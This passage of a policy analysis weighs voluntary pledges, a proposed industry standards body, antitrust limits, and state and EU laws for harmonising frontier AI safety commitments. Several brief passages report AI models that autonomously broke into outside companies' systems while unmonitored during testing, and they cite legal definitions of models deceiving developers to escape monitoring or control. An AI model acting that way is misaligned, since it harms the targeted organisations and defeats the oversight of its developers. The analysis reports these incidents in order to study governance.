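The chief executives were more cautious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". The six signatories disagree about how dangerous their systems are, so a text they could all accept was always likely to have little substance.

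Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, considers the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" because it offers a path towards a standard for self-regulation. But he adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Others accept self-regulation because they see no better option. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took this position in *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*, an article reviewing the 2023 commitments a year later. Nonnecke argued that without comprehensive federal legislation, the best the United States could do was demand that companies keep their promises. This argument would no longer hold if Congress passed such a law.

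The main objection to the accord is that it leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, an article for the Brookings Institution. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

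Supporters can reply that the accord already includes outside auditors, and that the companies presented it as a beginning. The first point is only partly convincing, because an auditor can only do as much as its access and instructions allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors have deep, secure access to non-public information and examine models that a company uses only internally. The accord's controls do apply during training, which is a good sign, but a company could satisfy the wording with a much shallower audit than the paper recommends. The second point is a prediction, which the companies can prove right only by agreeing on something more specific.

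Smaller developers worry instead that the largest companies will write rules to suit themselves. In early August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to agree on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The government kept the rules private and smaller labs were unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). An industry standard could cause the same resentment if three or six companies wrote it in private. A large company can also afford several layers of auditors much more easily than a start-up can.

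### From the Frontier Model Forum to a Standards Authority

The industry already has a body for cooperating on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, just after they signed the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum brings the companies' experts together and publishes reports on how they test models and reduce risks.

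The Frontier Model Forum's reports are useful groundwork for a common standard, but they mostly describe what companies do and leave each company free to choose. A typical example, *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), explains that developers usually combine several safeguards in layers and that their approaches differ for good reasons. For instance, a company that lets others download and modify its model cannot use all the protections available to one that keeps the model on its own servers. The report also lists "target levels of residual risk" among the things that vary, which means that companies differ in how much danger they will accept after applying their safeguards. A common standard for required responses would have to settle how much is acceptable.

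The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further than the Forum. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for a standards body in an essay in July 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then privately discussed creating one. Their talks began before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

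The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They turned to self-regulation when federal regulation stalled, the Chinese financial news service Cailian (财联社) reported in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). By late September they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. At the start of December 2026, they still had time to meet that target.

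This history weakens the claim that the industry prefers to govern itself. The three companies with the most detailed safety policies wanted government involvement and settled for a private body when they could not get it.

Their model is FINRA, the organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. If the Authority copied FINRA's powers, it could reach the fourth degree of harmonisation, common enforcement, which no joint pledge has come close to achieving. But it would have no government agency behind it and no law obliging developers to join, so a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

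The Authority's relationship to the accord is also unsettled. Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to help establish standards when they signed the accord, but they are not among the three companies that planned the Authority. If they stayed out of the Authority, the industry could end up with two groups writing standards. Before the signing, Cailian had also questioned whether the Authority would win broad acceptance in the industry and how it would divide its work with government regulators.

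### Which agreements competition law makes risky

Competition law restricts the agreements that competitors can make, including an agreement to write a standard together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, regardless of the justification. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Anyone whose business suffers from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

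The danger depends on what the companies agree to do:

| Agreement between AI developers | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same terms and test methods, and warn each other of dangerous abilities | Low | The companies still compete on products and prices, provided that they do not share commercial plans |
| Adopt the same minimum safeguards and certify those who comply | Moderate | This is often lawful, but the rules could shut out smaller rivals |
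| Refuse to deal with a developer that does not comply | High | Courts may treat it as a boycott |
| Delay releases or pause training together | High | It limits what customers can buy, much as a production quota does |

The risk therefore rises the more the companies harmonise their commitments. A common vocabulary is fairly safe, but a common promise to halt is among the riskiest commitments, even though it would probably do the most to prevent a disaster. A company is free to pause on its own, as OpenAI did with Astra. The risk comes from agreeing with its rivals that they will all pause.

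A safety motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument. They could try to distinguish their case by pointing to a specific model and the test it failed, but no court has ruled on such an agreement.

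Companies can also abuse standard-setting in ways the law is right to prevent. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was not immune from antitrust law. The smaller AI labs' complaints about private rule-making reflect a similar fear.

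Companies can use a joint standard to avoid doing better. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology under cover of an agreement to share it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. An AI standard could likewise discourage developers from going beyond the minimum, so it should state that members may adopt stricter rules.

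The White House's involvement in the accord gives companies only limited protection from antitrust suits. The current administration is unlikely to sue companies over an agreement it arranged, but a later administration, a state or a private plaintiff could still bring a case. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials could not make an illegal agreement lawful by knowingly going along with it. The accord's present terms carry little risk, since each company sets up its own controls, but companies would need lawyers at the regular meetings.

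Several forms of legal protection already exist, and each could serve as a model for AI:

- **Protection for standards bodies.** Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work, and an organisation that notifies the government in advance faces only single damages. To qualify, it must be open and balanced, with fair procedures and a right of appeal. A body that three companies controlled might not meet this test. The law also protects only the organisation, and leaves out the companies that take part in it.
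- **Agreements sponsored by the government.** The Defense Production Act lets the president's officials bring competitors together for national defence and gives those who follow the resulting plan a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Attorney General must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would do the job.
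- **A narrow exemption from Congress.** In 2015, Congress allowed companies to share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. A similar exemption could cover warnings about dangerous AI abilities, or go further and cover joint pauses.
- **Supervision by a regulator.** Courts have let stock exchanges and brokers' organisations enforce rules that might otherwise be illegal, because a federal agency oversees them. The protection stops where the oversight does. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their telephone lines to a dealer without giving him a hearing. It lost, because no agency had the power to review what it had done.

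That last case is a problem for the Standards Authority as the companies planned it in September. They want a body like FINRA but without government oversight. That oversight lets FINRA punish its members without constantly defending itself in court. The Authority could still publish tests and recommend safeguards with modest legal risk. It would probably need the backing of Congress or a federal agency to make developers halt or to exclude those that refused.

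## The case for a standard set by law

Supporters of legislation doubt that developers can create a common standard on their own. They argue that only a law can bind a company that does not want to take part, and that a law still applies if a company changes its mind. Developers could refuse to join the planned Standards Authority, or join and later leave.

California, New York and the European Union already have laws that cover frontier models. All three hold companies to their safety frameworks but let the companies decide most of what those frameworks contain.

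### Why supporters want binding rules

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is a persistent advocate of binding rules. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Wheeler replied in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) that governments should accept the offer only if they and civil society help write the standard and it is enforceable. Otherwise, he wrote, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

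Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, write in *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that they don't expect companies to restrain themselves. They blame the loss of privacy and the spread of misinformation online on business decisions that harmed society while the companies kept the profits. They expect many of those firms to do the same with AI and want an expert federal agency to set rules for them. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI disaster would also hurt the company that caused it, but the company would bear only part of the damage and so would still have too little reason to prevent one.

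Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, wants "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. Responding to the 2026 accord, he said that the American people bear the consequences when developers racing each other make unsafe decisions (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He does not think AI needs a special kind of law, and asks why policymakers should treat it differently from other products that can cause harm (Farrar 2026, *Harvard Expert*).

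Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and it doesn't require agreement on thresholds in advance. OpenAI already faces 38 lawsuits over a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in British Columbia, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026). The plaintiffs, who include the provincial government, accuse the company of failing to warn the police. But liability applies only after the harm is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Anthropic has also told investors that it is unclear which laws would apply to harm from its products.

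*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls for legal rules on how companies run their experiments. It points out that the models involved in the break-ins of summer 2026 were still in development or testing, and that the public had no access to them. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to any of these incidents.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for common thresholds. Regulators would define each risk level by listing tasks that a model at that level can do, so that companies no longer treat nearly identical models differently. On a sample scale for autonomy, a model reaches level 3 if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. No company could release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. A company that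 expected its next model to reach level 4 would have to stop development until it had adequate safeguards.

Ayobami cites the bank stress test as a precedent. It estimates whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks designed their own recession scenarios for these tests. After Congress changed the system in 2010, the Federal Reserve began to supply standard scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate losses. An AI regulator could likewise set the scenarios and thresholds and let developers choose some of their methods.

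### California's law, SB 53

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models and asked a group of experts for advice. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, followed in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

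The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including:

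- its thresholds for catastrophic abilities, and how it tests for them;
- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight;
- its response to safety incidents.

The company must describe its approach to each of these, but the act sets no minimum standard for that approach. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

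The act does fix one definition, that of a catastrophic risk, as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. OpenAI's Governance Framework uses the same figures, so it counts much smaller disasters as catastrophic than the company's Preparedness Framework does.

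When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders contributed to them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

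SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers the theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Unless the model deceived OpenAI in some other way, the company probably had no duty under the law to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

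### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to rewrite it to match California's law, SB 53, and Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York copied much of it word for word.

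The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same size limits, definition of catastrophic risk and ten topics. It differs mainly in how the state supervises companies:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for reporting on internal use | Every three months, or as the company specifies | Every three months, or as the state agrees |
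| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to add reporting duties | No general power | Yes |

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their owners and a contact. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and they also pay for the new office. The filing does not depend on whether the model is safe, so it is not a licence. But New York will have a permanent supervisor that can write rules, which could matter more in the long run than the slightly larger fines.

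### The European Union's Code of Practice

In the EU, by contrast, the law sets broad duties and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". These are normally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the Commission can add others. The figures come from the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

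The European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to have a "state-of-the-art" framework. A company must divide each main risk into tiers, say what safeguards each tier requires, and explain which risks it will accept. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These forecasts, which American law does not require, should give regulators some warning.

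The code also gives companies less room than SB 53 does to choose which dangers they cover. Its appendix lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, but the company must cover both in Europe because it has signed the code.

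The European code requires risk tiers to be measurable and based on what the model can do, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by how well the safeguards work. Under the code, companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must do so in advance, so that they cannot relax their standards when a launch is near. Signatories must use these criteria to decide whether to go ahead with development, release or use, according to the summary of Commitment 4 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

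Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must review it at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on it. The law firm BCLP notes that they must also submit a report on each model before putting it on the market. Under the code, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach caused by a model, even if nobody was hurt, so the code would cover more breaches than SB 53 does.

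*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, along with 13 others, including Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and ServiceNow. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Nvidia and the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. But Meta still has to obey the Act, as Euronews noted when the first rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The clearest advantage of law over a pledge is that a company can't escape its duties by refusing to sign.

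### How far these laws create a common standard

The three laws go furthest on enforcement, the fourth degree of harmonisation, and least far on thresholds and required responses.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Yes, for catastrophic risks and incidents | Yes, almost identical to California's | Yes |
| Common thresholds and tests | No | No | Partly: four compulsory risks and measurable tiers, but each company sets the level |
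| Common required responses | No | No | Partly: no release if the risk exceeds the company's own limit |
| Common enforcement | Yes, of each company's own framework | Yes, of each company's own framework | Yes, by the Commission |

These laws bind unwilling companies, but they protect less well against a company that changes its mind. California's SB 53 allows a developer to loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If OpenAI removed its promise to halt development at the Critical level, the law would require an explanation but would not prevent the change. The European code is stricter because a revised framework must still be "state-of-the-art", though the AI Office would have to decide what that means.

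A company can also have two policies, as OpenAI does. SB 53 defines "framework" broadly enough that both might count. If only OpenAI's Governance Framework counts, the promise to halt, which is in its Preparedness Framework, is still voluntary.

The fines in the American laws are small for companies of this size. California can impose at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of six developers, a company gained $0.5 billion by skipping a safeguard while the other five paid for the safeguard. A fine would have to exceed that amount to change its decision, or exceed $1 billion if the company had an even chance of being caught.

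European fines are much larger, up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In the example, a 3% fine would exceed $0.5 billion for any company with turnover above about $17 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might worry a developer more than a fine.

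### Enforcement so far

The first prominent test of SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment. The group said these were missing. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

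Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and it is unclear whether the office has acted on the complaint. The case shows how hard it may be to enforce a policy that a company wrote for itself. A court would have to decide what OpenAI meant, and OpenAI could avoid the same dispute in future by rewriting the sentence.

In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, private plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law, Duball reports. They also appear to cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the model acted autonomously.

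The European Commission has had its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

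An investigation would examine whether the AI Act covers development as well as release. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the tests because it exempts research. Signatories to the code, however, commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. If the lawyers are right, the EU will have the same gap that MacCarthy and Beier want American legislators to close.

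### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Duball reported in September that Trump opposes one and Congress is deadlocked. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

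Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would do the least to standardize thresholds. A developer might not know the government's threshold until the government blocked a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. One authority would then judge every such model, a large step towards common thresholds and responses even if companies kept their own frameworks.

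The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways the developers did not intend.

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI was still testing the model. Evaluators inside OpenAI, however, might have noticed that nobody was monitoring it, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim for damages. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

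### Informal control by the White House

The federal government already influences which models companies release, even without a statute. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

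Under SB 53, California publishes its rules but cannot stop a release merely because a model is dangerous. The White House has shown that it can get a model off the market, but it keeps its rules private. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies one standard to every developer or judges each case separately.

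### Objections to a legal standard

Legislatures are slow. The RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it, and Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since that first signing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete.

But a law does not have to contain every technical detail. New York's new office can add reporting duties without returning to the legislature, and the European code's requirement for "state-of-the-art" frameworks should become stricter as safety methods improve. Pascal also warns Farrar against waiting for perfect rules. He says governments hesitated over social media, and by the time they understood it, they could do little to change it. He adds that officials don't need deep technical knowledge to decide what to protect people from.

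Companies also fear conflicting laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the G7 countries to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Wheeler accepts that the concern is legitimate. Shen and Lim write in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53 but would prefer a consistent federal approach.

So far the laws overlap more than they conflict. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. Both states can also accept reports made under equivalent federal rules, if such rules are adopted. The differences between America and Europe are larger, but a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule. This costs money, but it would be impossible only if one government required something that another banned.

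A more serious objection is that a law like SB 53 may reward companies for promising less. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one. OpenAI's firm promise to halt could therefore create a legal risk that Anthropic avoids with its looser wording, and any lawyer advising a developer would notice that incentive. Anthropic replaced its firmer rules in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave a different reason, and the timing does not show that the law was the cause.

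Legislators could remove this incentive by setting minimum thresholds and responses themselves, as Ayobami proposes, but they would need confidence in the minimums they chose. If they copied what companies already do, they could give weak practices the authority of law, and a company could defend itself after an accident by showing it had complied.

Some critics worry more about who would control the regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control and prefers independent bodies to set standards and audit companies. This objection has some force, since all three federal proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw its models in June. But the White House would still have the power to block models without a new agency. A statute could at least require the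 government to publish its criteria and explain each decision to block a model.

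## The case against a single standard now

Two groups of critics doubt that companies or legislators know enough yet to write a common standard, and they draw opposite conclusions. One group thinks companies should keep trying different policies until they learn what works. The other thinks companies should not be building these systems without permission, and that a shared set of promises would make a reckless activity look respectable.

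### Too early to fix the rules

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest argument for experimentation. He worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he described work on the promises in such policies, which he called if-then commitments, as "experimenting and prototyping". He warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He thought governments could encourage companies to write such commitments, but that it was probably too early to prescribe particular ones.

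Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) extended the warning to voluntary standards in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that even pressure to follow those too soon could "obstruct progress". He compared AI with nuclear power, where regulators study a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely they are. AI could go wrong in far more ways, and nobody can collect accident statistics on models that do not exist yet. AI risk management could take decades to become as mature as nuclear risk management.

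Karnofsky therefore wants companies to treat a safety policy like a software product, releasing a rough version, finding its faults and improving it. He thinks critics should worry less about a policy's lack of rigour and more about whether the company keeps revising it and answers the questions it left open. If companies don't make rough commitments, he expects them to do very little until the risks are clearer. He disclosed in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

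Later research supports his warning against locking in measures too early. A standard written in 2024 might reasonably have required developers of downloadable models to use "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data beforehand seems to work better, so a fixed rule could have committed every such developer to the weaker method.

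Anthropic gave similar reasons for replacing its policy in February 2026. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk itself, others had little reason to follow.

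Fixed thresholds can also distort a company's judgement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, one justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A common threshold with a common penalty would give every developer the same incentive. But this is at least as much an argument for letting outsiders decide when a model has reached a threshold.

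Anthropic accepts much of that point. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also urges countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence". Anthropic would thus standardise how strong a safety argument must be before standardising the tests behind it.

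However, people learn from an experiment only if they can compare the results. OpenAI and Anthropic measure faster AI research against different baselines, so their experience will reveal little about which threshold is better. To learn from one another, companies need common terms and a common way of reporting results now, even if their safeguards continue to differ.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes that outsiders compare frameworks by grading each one from A to F on seven criteria, such as whether evidence supports its main choices and whether it would still work if something unexpected happened. Companies that want to look responsible might then compete for better grades. The paper notes that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, so two graders could disagree about the same framework.

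### Whether good practices spread

Separate policies can lead to a better standard only if companies copy what works. Karnofsky was counting on this in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025). He wanted companies to develop cheap, practical safety measures that their competitors might adopt, and to try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory.

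Companies have copied one another to some extent. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, publishing in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but the Seoul pledge, which governments had arranged, probably explains much of that increase.

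The spread of actual safeguards is better evidence. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic says some other companies now use filters for biological weapons similar to its own. Those companies may have reached the same solution independently, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as the leader. Still, the safeguards became more alike without a common standard.

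More demanding measures have spread less. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not matched Anthropic's rules on outside review, and Anthropic has not adopted OpenAI's duty to halt development at the Critical level. Companies seem willing to copy a filter that places little burden on them, but a competitor's example has not been enough to make them accept rules that could delay a product or give outsiders a say.

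### The lowest common denominator

Every company that joins a voluntary standard has to agree to it and can later leave, so the company least willing to accept limits has something close to a veto.

Suppose six developers are negotiating how long outside testers should have with a new model before its release. Five would accept six weeks, but the sixth will accept only one. If all six must agree, the standard requires one week, and five companies can claim full compliance while doing much less than they were prepared to do. If the five adopt a six-week standard without the sixth, it can release its models five weeks sooner than they can.

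Anthropic gives a related reason why it will not follow its own strictest recommendations alone. It writes in its current policy that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Some critics think a weak standard is worse than none. Simeon Campos was among the first to say so, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). Campos argued that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management, understated the danger, and let companies promise a lot while delivering little. Campos also objected to the name, writing that "catastrophic scaling" might be more accurate if nobody could rule out a 1% chance of human extinction from models at Anthropic's level 3.

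Akash Wasil worried in a 2023 comment that the main posts promoting the policies seemed to tell policymakers to ignore calls for a moratorium and "trust industry to find the pragmatic middle ground". An official who accepted this might see no need for a licensing system.

Supporters replied that they wanted regulation too. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good enough policies could reduce risk dramatically, and that even early ones made a pause more likely if a company could not get its protections ready. But he did not consider them a substitute for regulation. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic researcher welcomed public pressure for a pause but complained that the people calling for one had no coherent policy.

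A weak measure could waste the opportunity if legislators will act on AI only once, but it is a useful start if each measure gives officials experience and makes the next one easier. Events since 2023 offer some support for both views. The voluntary policies did not prevent legislation in California, New York or the European Union, and Anthropic says they helped to shape it. But the two American laws let companies choose most of what their frameworks contain, which is close to the outcome Wasil feared. Nobody can know what legislators would have done if the companies had promised nothing.

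Some supporters have since changed their minds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's February 2026 revision, one conceded that a critic's view had "aged better than mine". Another said the case for the policies had always depended on turning them into regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. A third participant replied that the lack of political support for slowing AI was an even bigger blow to those who wanted an immediate pause.

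That reply soon looked less convincing. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public campaign called Team Human that also demands an international agreement.

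Critics also fear that companies will keep raising the threshold for a pause as their models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020: a model behaves deceptively, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. In the summer of 2026, models went well beyond the toy example and broke into real companies' systems.

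Someone who favours experimentation could fairly answer that some of these conditions would have been bad triggers. Models that can carry out tasks on their own have turned out to be useful, and pausing at the first sign of that ability would have meant losing much of that benefit. But a company that can rewrite its own triggers will always be tempted to decide that the old ones were too strict.

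### A minimum that companies may exceed

A minimum standard would set rules that every member must meet but let any member do more. OpenAI could keep its promise to halt, and Anthropic could keep its rules on outside review. In the example of the six developers, five could still give testers six weeks.

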